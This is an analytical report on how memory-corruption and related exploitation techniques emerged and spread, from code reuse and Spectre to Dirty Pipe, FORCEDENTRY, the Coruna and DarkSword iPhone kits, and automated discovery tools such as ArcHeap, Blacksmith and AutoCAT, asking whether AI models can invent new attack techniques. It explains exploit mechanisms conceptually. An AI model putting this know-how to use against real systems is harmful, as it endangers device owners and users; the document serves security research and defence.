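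No single defence stopped all of these attacks. Chip makers changed the low-level software inside their processors, and Chrome began running each website in a separate process so that a page could reach fewer secrets. Google's engineers devised the retpoline, which uses specially arranged returns in place of certain jumps that an attacker can manipulate. In 2022 Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich showed with Retbleed that attackers could manipulate returns too on some AMD and Intel processors. In 2025 ETH researchers were still publishing new variants, including one that crossed the boundary between a cloud customer's virtual machine and software on the host.

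Spectre opened more targets than any other technique here, but attackers have made little visible use of it. In 2021, working exploit code appeared on VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files, yet documented attacks on real victims are hard to find. Spectre normally only reads memory, often slowly, and the attacker must already be running code on the machine that holds the secret, so attackers with easier routes had little reason to use it.

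### Dirty Pipe and its successors

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache. All programs share these copies, including programs allowed to read a file but not change it. If a kernel flaw lets an ordinary user alter a copy, every program that opens the file gets the altered version, even though the file on disk stays the same. The user can take over the machine by altering the copy of a program that runs with administrator rights, or of a file that lists the system's accounts.

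Attackers had already used this approach with Dirty COW, a flaw made public in 2016, but they had to win a race between two operations in the kernel. Max Kellermann, a programmer at a web-hosting software company, found a much more reliable way by accident. A customer's log files kept getting corrupted, and after months he traced the problem to the kernel. When a program passed part of a cached file through a pipe, a channel for sending data between programs, the kernel could treat the file's cached copy as ordinary memory and let the program write to it. He published the flaw as Dirty Pipe on March 7, 2022.

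An exploit of this kind never diverts the kernel from its normal instructions, so control-flow integrity doesn't detect it. The attacker also doesn't need to know any kernel addresses, so address randomisation doesn't stop it. Seven weeks after Kellermann's announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Dirty Pipe to its list of flaws that attackers were using.

One kernel update fixed the vulnerability Kellermann discovered, but the technique of turning a write to the page cache into full control still works whenever someone finds another flaw that allows such a write, as several people did four years later. On April 29, 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, which its AI-based tool Xint Code had found after about an hour of scanning, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). The researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a chain of two flaws, on May 7.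 By then attackers were already exploiting Copy Fail, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Fragnesia, which William Bowling discovered with the V12 security team, followed on May 13 and belongs to the same family, according to the disclosure quoted on Openwall (2026).

The SANS Internet Storm Center traces Copy Fail and Dirty Frag to the same shortcut in different parts of the kernel. To save time, the kernel encrypts or decrypts some data in place instead of copying it. If that memory is the page cache of a file the user can read but not write, the kernel overwrites the file's cached contents. Each discoverer took a known goal and looked for another place where the kernel allowed it. Theori's tool therefore found a new vulnerability, not a new technique, but the vulnerability was enough to give attackers control of the major Linux distributions.

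Defenders have mostly responded to one flaw at a time. After Copy Fail, administrators could switch off the kernel module it used, but the University of Cologne warned that Dirty Frag worked even with that module off. The university's notice also said that Dirty Frag affected kernels released since 2017. So the flaws had existed for about five years before Dirty Pipe showed people how to exploit them, and nobody reported them for another four.

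### FORCEDENTRY's computer inside an image decoder

In September 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, announced that it had recovered an exploit from a Saudi activist's iPhone. It named the exploit FORCEDENTRY and attributed it to the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. The attack arrived as an iMessage and worked without the owner touching anything. Apple fixed the flaw that month.

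Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero analysed the exploit in *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit* (2021). The message carried a PDF file disguised as an animated image. The PDF contained a picture in JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages, and Apple's decoder for that format had an overflow. The overflow let the attackers read and write memory beyond the picture. But to get past address randomisation they had to do arithmetic on addresses they found there, and they could not send follow-up instructions. A web page can run a script to do this arithmetic, but JBIG2 has no scripting language.

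The attackers built a small computer out of JBIG2 drawing commands, an unusually clear example of Dullien's weird machines. JBIG2 can combine two pieces of a picture with simple logical operations, for example turning a dot black only if it is black in both pieces. A computer's basic circuits perform the same operations. The attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build registers, an adder and a way to compare numbers, then ran the rest of the attack on this computer.

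The JBIG2 computer is probably more ingenious than anything in the Java or page-cache attacks. But it needs a decoder with the right kind of overflow and a format that offers logical operations, and it helps only when the attacker has no easier way to calculate. Apple restricted the image formats that this part of iMessage would accept and moved animated-image decoding into a tighter sandbox. Nobody appears to have used the technique against another product.

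A less famous part of FORCEDENTRY, its sandbox escape, did prove reusable. The exploit sent another program a serialised object containing an expression, which that program evaluated. Apple limited what such expressions could do, but in 2023 researchers at the security company Trellix showed that these limits were easy to get around and described a whole class of similar flaws in iOS and macOS. This technique is closer to the Java attacks than to the computer that made FORCEDENTRY famous.

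| Case | New idea | What it opened | From idea to wide use | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reuse (1997–2007) | Build the attack from code already in the program | Programs protected by non-executable memory | 13 years from return-into-libc, three from return-oriented programming | Control-flow integrity and shadow stacks |
| Java gadget chains (2015) | Nest ordinary objects so that rebuilding them runs a command | Business software that accepts serialised objects | Nine months | Refuse untrusted objects or allow only listed types |
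| Spectre (2018) | Recover secrets from work the processor has discarded | Most modern processors | Months among researchers, little visible use by attackers | Changes to processors, compilers and browsers |
| Page-cache overwrite (Dirty Pipe, 2022) | Reliably alter the shared copy of a file the user may only read | Linux systems with a suitable kernel flaw | Seven weeks for Dirty Pipe, four years to its successors | A patch for each flaw |
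| FORCEDENTRY (2021) | Build a computer from image-drawing commands | Apple devices with one decoder flaw | No known reuse of the computer | A patch and tighter limits on image decoding |

### How much of it was new?

Most of return-oriented programming already existed when Shacham named it. Roemer and colleagues credit others with reusing code, chaining functions, borrowing short fragments and building loops. They also call Krahmer the first to rely only on short fragments, although Shacham had noted in 2007 that Krahmer's attack still depended on library functions. On either account, Shacham's main step was to generalise, by treating libc as material for building a language rather than as a list of functions.

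Code reuse was a new way of seeing the machine, but not a complete break from earlier attacks. Attackers had been reusing code for years, though they thought of what they did as injecting it. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues point out in *Exploit Programming* that even the classic overflow relied on the program's own code to copy the attacker's data into place and then jump to it.

The Java attacks are less new in principle. Frohoff describes them as code reuse, like return-oriented programming, and credits Stefan Esser with applying that idea to PHP objects by 2010. Wouter Coekaerts had attacked Java serialisation in a similar way in 2011. Frohoff calls his and Lawrence's techniques "somewhat novel", which seems about right. Their contribution was to find a chain in a library that almost everyone had installed.

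Finding it was still hard. Breen writes that nearly two years earlier, he and a colleague had set out to find this kind of flaw in Java or a common library, because they knew how much it would expose to attack. They had the right idea and access to the code, but they found only some promising leads and nothing that would run a command.

Spectre is the best candidate for what Boden called transformational creativity. People had been measuring caches to steal secrets for more than a decade, and every processor designer understood speculative execution, but combining the two meant giving up the assumption, which almost everyone relied on, that discarded work doesn't matter. Horn and Kocher gave it up independently, and Fogh came close, so several people who knew the same literature could have taken this step. Most later variants look like exploration of the space that Spectre opened.

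Dirty Pipe involved the least invention. Dirty COW had already shown what an attacker could do with the page cache, and Kellermann found the new flaw by persistently investigating a small corruption in a customer's files. That took a different skill from inventing an attack.

Of these four advances, only Spectre clearly required someone to abandon an assumption the field depended on, though Shacham's generalisation may have too. An AI that could only recombine known techniques might still adapt an idea from PHP to Java, or find another kernel routine that writes to the wrong memory, and either step can open thousands of targets.

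The techniques that spread relied on something many targets shared, such as libc, a popular Java library, speculative execution in processors, or the Linux page cache. Originality did not determine how many targets a technique opened. FORCEDENTRY's virtual computer was more inventive than a Java gadget chain, but Apple could block it with a patch and a few restrictions.

These cases are a biased sample, though. People remember the techniques that spread, and histories trace them backwards, which makes each one look like the natural next step. Nobody writes histories of the ideas that led nowhere, so nobody knows how many clever combinations fail for each one that works. Even successful ideas can go unused for years. Researchers described HTTP request smuggling in 2005, but the field mostly ignored it until Kettle revived it in 2019. Frohoff and Lawrence's talk might have stayed obscure too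 if Kaiser and Breen had not attacked well-known products.

Secrecy also distorts the sample. FORCEDENTRY became public only because Citizen Lab examined a phone that had been attacked with it. The best work of intelligence agencies and spyware companies may include more radical inventions than the public record does, or it may be mostly old methods applied with great care.

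## How often does a hardened target need a new technique?

AI's inability to invent techniques limits what it can attack only if hardened targets require new ones fairly often. The best records for checking this cover zero-days, vulnerabilities that attackers use before the maker has released a fix. The attackers in these records include intelligence agencies and spyware companies, which have the resources to invent a technique when they need one.

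### What Project Zero counted in 2021 and 2022

*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) covers 58 zero-day attacks, more than twice as many as in any earlier year since Google's Project Zero began tracking publicly known ones in 2014. Stone judged only two to be novel, and both came from FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One built a computer out of drawing commands. The other escaped a sandbox using only logic errors, which are mistakes in a program's rules, whereas attackers normally corrupt memory.

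The other 56 followed familiar patterns. Thirty-nine of the 58 involved memory corruption, mostly of well-known kinds. Linux developers had discussed one of the Android flaws in 2016 and written a patch for it, but nobody submitted the patch. Two researchers, Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi, had found another of the flaws, in Apple's kernel, by looking for variants of an older one, and they described it at a conference in April 2021. The attackers who used it against Macs relied on the same exploitation technique that the talk described.

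Two out of 58 is about 3 percent, but that figure is uncertain. Exploit samples were public for only five of the 58, and Stone acknowledged that her review could really analyse only the vulnerabilities. She could tell that a bug was of a familiar kind, but usually not how the attackers had used it to take control. She also asked whether investigators keep finding familiar bugs because they know how to detect them. Messaging apps are obvious targets for spies, yet Project Zero had recorded only two zero-days in them since 2014.

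Google's review of 2022, *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), recorded 41 zero-days. Seventeen of them, just over 40 percent, were variants of vulnerabilities that were already public, up from a quarter in 2020, according to Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that investigators had caught attackers using in 2020 or 2021. The review of 2022 gave no figure for novelty.

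Variants often exist because a software maker blocks the route one attacker took but leaves the underlying mistake in place. The first Windows zero-day of 2022 got around an incomplete fix for one from 2021. In another case, developers completely fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software underneath Apple's Safari browser, in 2013 but accidentally brought it back in 2016. Stone (2022) concluded from cases like these that attackers don't need novel bugs.

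That describes bugs, though, and premise 2 is about techniques. An attacker might need a new technique to exploit a variant if the maker has added a mitigation since the original bug, and a textbook method may be enough for a completely new bug. The totals are also uncertain. Google later raised its count for 2021 from 58 to 69, while the security firm Mandiant counted 80.

Some attackers in 2022 did not need a zero-day. A researcher reported a flaw in a widely used Android graphics driver that July, and the chip designer ARM released a fix in October. By November attackers were exploiting the flaw on unpatched phones, and Android did not include the fix in its security updates until April 2023. Google pointed out that during such a delay, an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public, works as well as a zero-day.

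Google's kernelCTF programme could supply a better measure of novelty, because its judges see each exploit. The share of successful submissions that earn a novelty bonus would probably overstate how often a new technique is needed, because the bonus encourages entrants to add something new even when an old method would have worked. The GhostLock exploit probably succeeded without a new technique, but a single example can't show how often that happens.

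### Attacks on hardened and unhardened products in 2025

Zero-day attacks have since become more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which now tracks them for the company, counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The report does not estimate how many of the attacks used a new technique, but it describes several in enough detail to judge whether they did.

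Nearly half of the 90 zero-days affected business software and network equipment, often because of basic mistakes such as failing to check input. Few of these products count as hardened targets. One attack on SonicWall's remote-access appliances combined a zero-day with two flaws the company had already patched. For one step, the attackers used ysoserial, a tool for attacking Java programs that Frohoff and Lawrence had released ten years earlier.

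A case involving Samsung phones is more relevant and closely resembles the photo viewer with the buffer overflow. Between July 2024 and February 2025, people uploaded several suspicious pictures to VirusTotal. The pictures exploited a memory flaw in an image library found only on Samsung devices. A Samsung service that could read all the owner's photos and videos used this library, and the part that handled untrusted pictures had no separate sandbox.

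The attackers needed some tricks to get past address randomisation. But Samsung had built the library without control-flow integrity, even though it shipped in a flagship product, so the attackers could take over by reusing the program's own code. One flaw gave them every photo and video on the phone, and they did not need to attack the kernel. Charrier and colleagues have not confirmed that anyone exploited this flaw before Samsung fixed it, but they say two zero-days from 2025 could be exploited under identical conditions.

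They also found evidence for premise 2. As phone makers added new security boundaries, spyware companies found new techniques for getting past them, and some attacks began to need three or more vulnerabilities. Even so, attackers often went around a strong defence instead of defeating it. The browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that the group analysed all used flaws in the operating system or the graphics software that the browser depends on, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox.

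### Coruna and DarkSword

Investigators rarely see a complete set of professional exploits, but they did in 2025, when a criminal group accidentally published a version of an iPhone exploit kit with its internal names and comments intact. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the kit, which contained 23 exploits forming five complete chains. Together, the chains covered iPhones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023.

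| Job | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| Read and write the browser's memory | 5 |
| Get past pointer authentication | 5 |
| Escape the browser's sandbox | 2 |
| Take control of the kernel | 6, one of which only reads information |
| Get past the Page Protection Layer | 5 |

Ten of the 23 exploits exist only to defeat two of Apple's mitigations, pointer authentication and the Page Protection Layer. With pointer authentication, the processor adds a cryptographic signature to certain stored addresses and checks the signature before using them, so an attacker cannot simply overwrite an address. The Page Protection Layer stops even an attacker who controls the kernel from changing which memory is allowed to run code. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the most advanced exploits in the kit used techniques and bypasses that nobody had published.

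This is the best public evidence for premise 2. It also suggests the 3 percent figure for 2021 was too low, because investigators who could examine whole exploits found unpublished techniques. The security company iVerify argues more broadly that public knowledge does not cover the methods needed to turn a vulnerability into a working iPhone exploit.

But the developers did not need a new idea each time. The code names of the five pointer authentication bypasses suggest only two families, "breezy" and "seedbell", which the developers adapted to successive versions of iOS. If the names are a reliable guide, the developers relied on the same two ideas for more than four years. At least three of the five exploits against the Page Protection Layer used specific vulnerabilities that Apple later fixed. Under Microsoft's bounty rules, vulnerabilities like these would probably have counted as errors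 in implementing a mitigation, for which Microsoft pays much less than for a break in the mitigation's design.

The kernel exploits also reused earlier work. Kaspersky's *Coruna*, which counts five of them, found that all were built from the same source code and differed only in the vulnerabilities they used. One was an updated version of an exploit from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky had discovered on its own employees' iPhones and made public in 2023. The developers wrote two of the others after that disclosure. They had to do some new work after losing their vulnerabilities, but they kept most of their method.

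A second kit, DarkSword, attacked newer iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. It used six vulnerabilities, three of them zero-days, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Two of the six were flaws in Safari's JavaScript engine, each with its own exploit. After gaining their first primitives, both exploits used the same method to gain the ability to read and write memory, then the same bypass of pointer authentication.

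DarkSword worked without bypassing the Page Protection Layer because its developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, including the spyware that ran at the end. The Page Protection Layer and a newer Apple mechanism, the Secure Page Table Monitor, stop attackers from running program files that Apple has not approved. JavaScript runs inside an engine already on the phone, so this restriction did not apply. Coruna's developers, by contrast, had used five separate exploits to bypass the Page Protection Layer. DarkSword's developers needed considerable skill to connect JavaScript to the phone's internal functions, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was a new technique.

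### Attacks that change only data

Old techniques keep working partly because of gaps in deployment. They also keep working because many mitigations protect a program's control flow, the order in which it runs its instructions, and an attacker can often succeed without changing that order.

Suppose the photo viewer has a children's mode that hides private albums, and a value in memory records whether the mode is on. An attacker who can overwrite that value can open the albums. The overwrite changes only data, and the viewer still runs its own instructions in their normal order, so control-flow integrity detects no violation and a shadow stack detects no altered return address.

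In 2005, the year control-flow integrity appeared, Chen, Xu and colleagues published *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*. The paper showed that these attacks worked on real file-transfer, remote-login and web servers. The attacks targeted data that mattered to security, such as a user's identity number or a record of whether someone had logged in. In one file-transfer server, an attacker could gain an administrator's powers just by changing the stored identity number.

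*Data-Oriented Programming*, by Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016), showed that such attacks could do much more than earlier examples suggested. Each of those had depended on finding a particularly useful value. An ordinary program contains many small operations that copy, add or compare values. An attacker who can corrupt the data these operations use, and keep the program repeating a loop that contains them, can make it perform a calculation of the attacker's choosing. Like return-oriented programming, this reuses code already in the program, but the program never leaves a path that its programmers intended.

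Hu and colleagues examined nine real programs and found that eight contained the operations needed to simulate arbitrary computations. They also built three complete attacks, including one that changed memory permissions and one that made a program take instructions over the network. All three worked with non-executable memory and address randomisation switched on.

Dirty Pipe belongs to the same family, since it let attackers take over Linux machines by altering the cached contents of files. A kernel's records of what each user is allowed to do are another natural target. These attacks have a long published history, so a model could have learned them from its training data. An attacker facing a new control-flow defence may therefore turn to a method that is 20 years old.

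Software can defend against data-only attacks by checking that only the expected instructions have changed a value, but doing this everywhere slows a program down a lot. Memory tagging can stop the overflow that changes the value. Neither helps much if the kernel's own logic lets the attacker write to the wrong place, as it did with Dirty Pipe.

### Reviving a technique in newer code

A mitigation can also block a technique in the code where attackers have used it but leave the same idea usable elsewhere. In *Mitigated Does Not Mean Gone*, Oh (2026) argues that language models are especially good at finding such places. His main example is a method for attacking browsers that Samuel Groß published in 2016.

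A JavaScript engine must track each value's type. If a flaw makes it treat an object as a number, an attacker can learn the object's address in memory. If a flaw makes it treat a number as an object, the attacker can get it to accept prepared data as a real object. Groß used these two primitives to forge an array whose contents appeared to be at any address he chose, which let him read and write memory there through the array.

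Between 2018 and 2020, Apple introduced three mitigations that interfered with this method on its devices. The browser confined the contents of arrays to a separate region of memory and randomised the labels that identify object types. Pointer authentication protected some of the addresses that attackers had been forging. Oh says that people in browser security treated the method as no longer viable.

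In 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for an exploit. Claude recognised that it could build Groß's two primitives, but it needed to write to memory to forge the array that would let it write to memory. It solved this with WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers run alongside JavaScript. A recent addition to WebAssembly lets programs define records with several fields, and the engine reads each field at a fixed distance from the record's address. Claude supplied a false address, which let it read and write the memory it needed. It then returned to forging arrays, which it called "the classic approach".

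Oh reports that Claude did much the same in his own research without his mentioning Groß's paper. He concludes that each mitigation stops one version of an idea and that new browser features keep making more versions possible.

But his evidence is weak. The mitigations he lists protect Safari's engine, and the published exploit attacked Firefox's, so Claude had not found a way around any of them. His second case concerns a target he does not name, so nobody else can check it. Claude could have learned the method in training whether or not he mentioned the paper. Two of the three mitigations had also already been bypassed. His own references include public bypasses of the randomised labels from 2019 and 2020, and Groß himself had shown in 2020 how to get around the separate region for arrays.

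Evidence from human attackers supports the general idea better. In 2019 Groß examined a series of exploits used against iPhones and found that the attackers appeared to have fitted new bugs into an old exploit. DarkSword's developers were still doing this six years later. Both of their Safari exploits began by building the two primitives that Groß had described in 2016. Most of the published method still worked, and the developers needed something extra only to bypass pointer authentication, a mitigation they could not avoid on iPhones that had it.

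### Friction and hard barriers

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes mitigations that add friction from mitigations that set a hard barrier. Friction, such as the mitigations that Payer calls tedious, only slows an attack, and Anthropic expects it to protect much less as models work through the extra steps at a large scale. Anthropic thinks hard barriers, which an attacker cannot get past through effort alone, are still worth having.

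The company's examples of hard barriers were randomising the kernel's addresses and preventing memory from being both writable and executable. These are surprising choices because attackers have long had standard ways around both.

The distinction is clearer in terms of what the attacker lacks. An attacker who doesn't know where the kernel's code is can't make progress by working longer, and a wrong guess may crash the machine. Once they read a single address out of memory, they can get past the mitigation in moments. Friction, by contrast, adds roughly the same amount of work to every new exploit, however many the attacker has written before.

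Premise 2 therefore depends entirely on hard barriers, since a mitigation that only adds friction never requires a new technique. To get past a hard barrier, an attacker needs something specific, but not necessarily a new technique. Coruna's developers found vulnerabilities in the Page Protection Layer itself. The attackers who targeted Samsung found a library where the barrier was missing, and DarkSword's developers designed their attack so that the barrier did not matter. A new technique is necessary only when all these alternatives fail, and its inventor can then reuse it, as Coruna's developers apparently did with their two families of bypasses.

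### Why the past may be a poor guide

All of these figures come from a time when old techniques still worked on most targets. Attackers who have a working method gain little by inventing another, so the low rate of novelty shows that they rarely needed to. The rate is therefore poor evidence of what attackers would do if defenders blocked the old methods. Stone wrote that the goal was to create that situation, so that whenever investigators caught an exploit, the attackers would have to start from scratch by finding a new vulnerability, learning an unfamiliar part of the system and developing a new method of exploitation.

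Some newer defences could come much closer to this than the older ones did. Non-executable memory and control-flow integrity each block a late step in an attack, after the attacker has already corrupted memory, so attackers could move from injecting code to reusing it and then to changing only data. All three approaches depend on corrupted memory. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most of that corruption, and memory tagging detects much of it, as in the Memory Integrity Enforcement that Apple introduced with its 2025 iPhones. If such a defence worked perfectly, return-oriented programming, data-oriented programming and Groß's browser method would all fail against the code it protected, and knowing published variations on them would not help a model.

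Browsers offer some evidence that hardening can change how attackers behave. Known zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 90 zero-days in 2025. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the defences are working, although they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Ki Chan Ahn, who develops exploits for a company that sells them, told a conference in 2023 that new mitigations were making browsers harder to exploit and giving exploit developers a reason to look for other targets.

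For now, attackers can usually look for other kinds of flaws, since memory corruption accounted for only about 35 percent of the zero-days in 2025. Most of the other zero-days were not in hardened targets, though. Memory errors are still a leading way into browsers and kernels, where defenders have the best chance of making the old techniques useless.

Even on a hardened target, attackers could exploit logic errors, which neither memory tagging nor a memory-safe language prevents. FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape was a rare example in 2021, but Trellix has since published research on similar flaws, so a model's training data can now include the technique.

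## Can a search procedure invent a technique?

Coruna's developers used some unpublished methods, so attacks on hardened targets sometimes involve invention. The usual argument that a language model could not have supplied those methods starts from how models learn.

### The case from training data

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its knowledge of exploitation therefore comes from text about methods people have already worked out.

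Very little of that text shows anyone inventing a technique. *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (Yun, Kapil and Kim, 2020) lists 13 publications between 2001 and 2016 that introduced 28 new techniques for exploiting the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. That is fewer than two techniques a year in a heavily studied area. Write-ups also tend to present the finished method and leave out the failed attempts, so a model trained on them learns little about how to get from a problem to an idea.

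Learning to predict text may also make it harder for a model to invent techniques. Training raises the probability a model gives to the words people wrote, so an idea that contradicts the literature should get a low probability. Before Spectre, people who wrote about processors assumed that discarded computations don't matter, and a model that predicted their writing well would have given a low probability to text that contradicted this assumption.

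These are better reasons to doubt a model that answers once, from memory, than one that can try many times and test every attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a workable idea, 10,000 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, and 30,000 have about a 95 percent chance. An automatic test can then identify any that work. But if the odds are one in a trillion, no realistic budget is enough, and if every attempt repeats the same mistake, extra attempts add nothing. The objection in Infosecurity Magazine, that a hundred runs of one model produce variations of one kind, amounts to a claim that the attempts aren't independent.

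Besides predicting text, a system can learn through reinforcement learning. It tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed, so it can learn to do something that no text describes.

### Invention as search

Finding a new technique can be treated as a search. A search needs a space of possibilities, a generator that proposes candidates from that space, and a verifier that tests them. The generator doesn't need earlier examples of successful candidates. For exploitation, Dullien's work on weird machines suggests that the space is all the sequences of inputs an attacker could send to the target. Nearly all of these sequences are useless, so the generator has to avoid most of the space.

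According to Heelan, a task must meet two conditions before a group can "industrialise" it, meaning that the group's output depends on how much model use it can pay for. First, an agent must be able to search the space of solutions without human help. This requires a suitable environment and tools, and a model good enough to react sensibly to what it finds, because otherwise extra spending only produces more failures. Second, the task must have an accurate, fast and automatic verifier.

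Heelan considers exploit development an ideal case, because a verifier only needs to check whether the target has done something it normally can't do. In some of his tests, the JavaScript interpreter couldn't connect to a network. The exploit had to make it start another program that connected to a waiting listener, and if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked. As Heelan made the tasks harder, spending more on computing kept producing solutions, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models.

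He adds that it helps if the agent can search on its own copy of the target and use only the finished solution on the real one. Someone moving through a company's network can't do this, because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. But work on a new exploitation technique can usually happen offline.

But Heelan was writing about exploits, and his agents found no new generic break. Three older systems, ArcHeap, Blacksmith and AutoCAT, are a better test of whether search can find techniques. They did not use language models, so their findings did not come from training on written descriptions of known techniques.

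### How ArcHeap searches

The photo viewer gets memory for a picture from an allocator, which is shared code that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. Many allocators store data beside each block, such as its size and, once the block is free, the addresses of other free blocks. An overflow can change this data, and the allocator may then write to an address the attacker chose or hand out memory that is already in use. Because many programs share an allocator, a method for misusing it works in many kinds of software.

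Yun and colleagues built ArcHeap to look for such methods automatically. Their main target was ptmalloc2, the default allocator in Linux.

1. Define the actions. ArcHeap can request a block, return one, write ordinary data into a block or a separate area of memory, or trigger a bug. The researchers supplied six kinds of bug, such as writing past the end of a block or returning the same block twice. Each candidate attack may use only one kind, though it can use it repeatedly, because a real attacker rarely has several bugs to choose from.
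2. Generate a random sequence of actions. Completely random choices would almost never work. If ArcHeap picked block sizes evenly from all 64-bit numbers, it would choose one in ptmalloc2's smallest class about once in 2<sup>57</sup> tries. It therefore picks a range of sizes first, which raises the chance to more than one in four. It also writes mostly near the edges of blocks, where allocators tend to keep their notes, and uses values that could pass for sizes or addresses.
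3. Run the sequence and check for a primitive. ArcHeap does not try to take over a program. It checks whether the allocator has handed out a block that overlaps another or lies somewhere the attacker chose. It also keeps a second copy of its own records. If an action changes the original records when it should not have touched them, the two copies no longer match, and ArcHeap has found a way to write to memory that should have been out of reach.
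4. Remove the unnecessary actions. ArcHeap leaves out one action at a time and runs the rest again. If the primitive still appears, that action was not needed. This step removed 84 percent of the material on average and left programs of about 26 lines.
5. Give the short program to a person, who works out why it succeeds and compares it with published techniques.

ArcHeap found five previously unknown techniques for attacking the ptmalloc2 allocator. One makes it return the same block twice, in a part of the allocator where people had thought this unpromising because of the extensive checks. Another has the same effect as the published "house of einherjar" technique but doesn't require the attacker to learn a heap address first, so address randomisation is less of an obstacle. The maintainers of how2heap, a standard public collection of heap techniques, had added one of the five by the time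 the paper appeared.

In repeated tests, two of the new techniques took about 20 seconds each to find on average. The improved house of einherjar took over 14 hours, and one of three runs failed to find it within the 24-hour limit.

Yun and colleagues compared ArcHeap with HeapHopper, a tool that systematically tries combinations of actions and was designed to check known techniques. Without hints about particular techniques, HeapHopper found three of eight known techniques and none of the four new ones in the comparison, while ArcHeap found all twelve. But when the researchers gave ArcHeap the order of steps in each known technique, it found only five of the eight, because fixing the order gave it fewer chances to arrange memory correctly.

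The search also had limits. Yun and colleagues tried ArcHeap on ten other allocators and found techniques for seven, including DieHarder, an allocator built for security. It found nothing in Scudo, FreeGuard or Guarder within 24 hours, which the researchers attribute to the secure design of those three. Even in ptmalloc2, ArcHeap never reached three of the 21 security checks. Two of them required such a precise relationship between block sizes that random choices were unlikely to produce it.

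People supplied a lot of what made ArcHeap work. They chose the kinds of bug and the effects that counted as success, and they noticed what different allocators have in common. If an allocator stored sizes in an unusual format, the search might fail until someone adjusted the generator.

All five techniques also have close published relatives, so in Boden's terms ArcHeap explored a space without transforming it. The same is probably true of some of the 28 techniques that people published, one of which was published as "Yet another free() exploitation technique". A definition of invention that excludes ArcHeap's techniques would therefore also exclude a fair number of human ones.

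### Blacksmith's uneven patterns

Blacksmith attacks memory chips. These store data in tightly packed rows, and a program that accesses one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers disclosed this weakness, known as Rowhammer, in 2014 (The Hacker News, 2021). It lets an attacker change memory they have no permission to write to. Chip makers responded with Target Row Refresh, a defence inside the chip that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours before any bits flip. They did not publish how it works.

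In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues noticed that every published attack accessed its chosen rows evenly. That maximised the number of accesses but made the rows easy for the defence to detect. Memory chips had become easier to disturb as they shrank, so an attacker could use an irregular pattern with fewer accesses and still succeed.

The researchers wrote a program that randomly varies when, how often and how intensely a pattern accesses each memory row, then checks whether any bits have flipped. This mostly random search produced a generic bypass of an undocumented mitigation. According to the team's *Poster*, the program succeeded on all 40 of the memory modules they tested, 2.6 times as many as the best earlier method, and flipped 87 times as many bits on average. SecurityWeek reports that the modules came from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix.

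But it did so only after people had the decisive idea, which was to drop the assumption that an attack should access its rows evenly. The program then explored the uneven patterns this allowed. A search limited to even patterns would never have tried the ones that worked.

### AutoCAT's guessing game

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to look for attacks that time the processor's cache, as the last step of Spectre does. It turned the problem into a guessing game.

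At the start of each round, the environment picks a secret address for the victim program. At each step, the agent, which controls the attacker's program, can read one of its own addresses and see whether the read was fast or slow, let the victim use the secret address, or guess what the address is. A correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty. Every step also carries a small penalty, which favours short attacks.

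The agent starts without any examples of attacks. As *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) explains, its neural network uses the agent's actions and observations so far to estimate the total reward that each possible action will lead to. These estimates improve over many rounds until the agent has learned a sequence of actions that reveals the secret.

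AutoCAT rediscovered known attacks and found a new one, which Luo and colleagues named StealthyStreamline. It avoids detectors that count how often data is missing from the cache, and on real processors it leaks information up to 71 percent faster than the best earlier attacks of its kind. AutoCAT also worked on processors whose makers had not disclosed how the cache decides what to discard, a detail that can take people up to 100 hours to reconstruct. The researchers sorted AutoCAT's attack sequences by hand to see which were new, and tested StealthyStreamline on several Intel processors.

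AutoCAT was not trained on text, so it is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a machine must get its techniques from publications. Its makers compare it to the systems that found new openings in Go, which people had played for thousands of years. But the evidence is weak because AutoCAT's game, like Go, had fixed rules. AutoCAT could not have discovered Spectre, because no action in its game made a processor guess wrongly.

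| System | Search space | Method | Main finds | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcHeap | Sequences of memory requests, writes and bugs | Random generation, shaped by common allocator designs | Five techniques for Linux's default allocator | Kinds of bug, useful effects and likely places to write |
| Blacksmith | Irregular patterns of memory access | Random variation of timing and intensity | A bypass that worked on all 40 modules | The idea of using uneven patterns |
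| AutoCAT | Sequences of cache reads, victim actions and guesses | Reinforcement learning | StealthyStreamline and ways past several defences | The rules and rewards of the game |

### What a verifier cannot judge

A verifier can check whether an exploit works, but not whether the idea behind it is new. ArcHeap's automatic check could not distinguish some of the new techniques from older ones that started from the same bug and had the same effect. People had to read the short programs to see that the cause was different.

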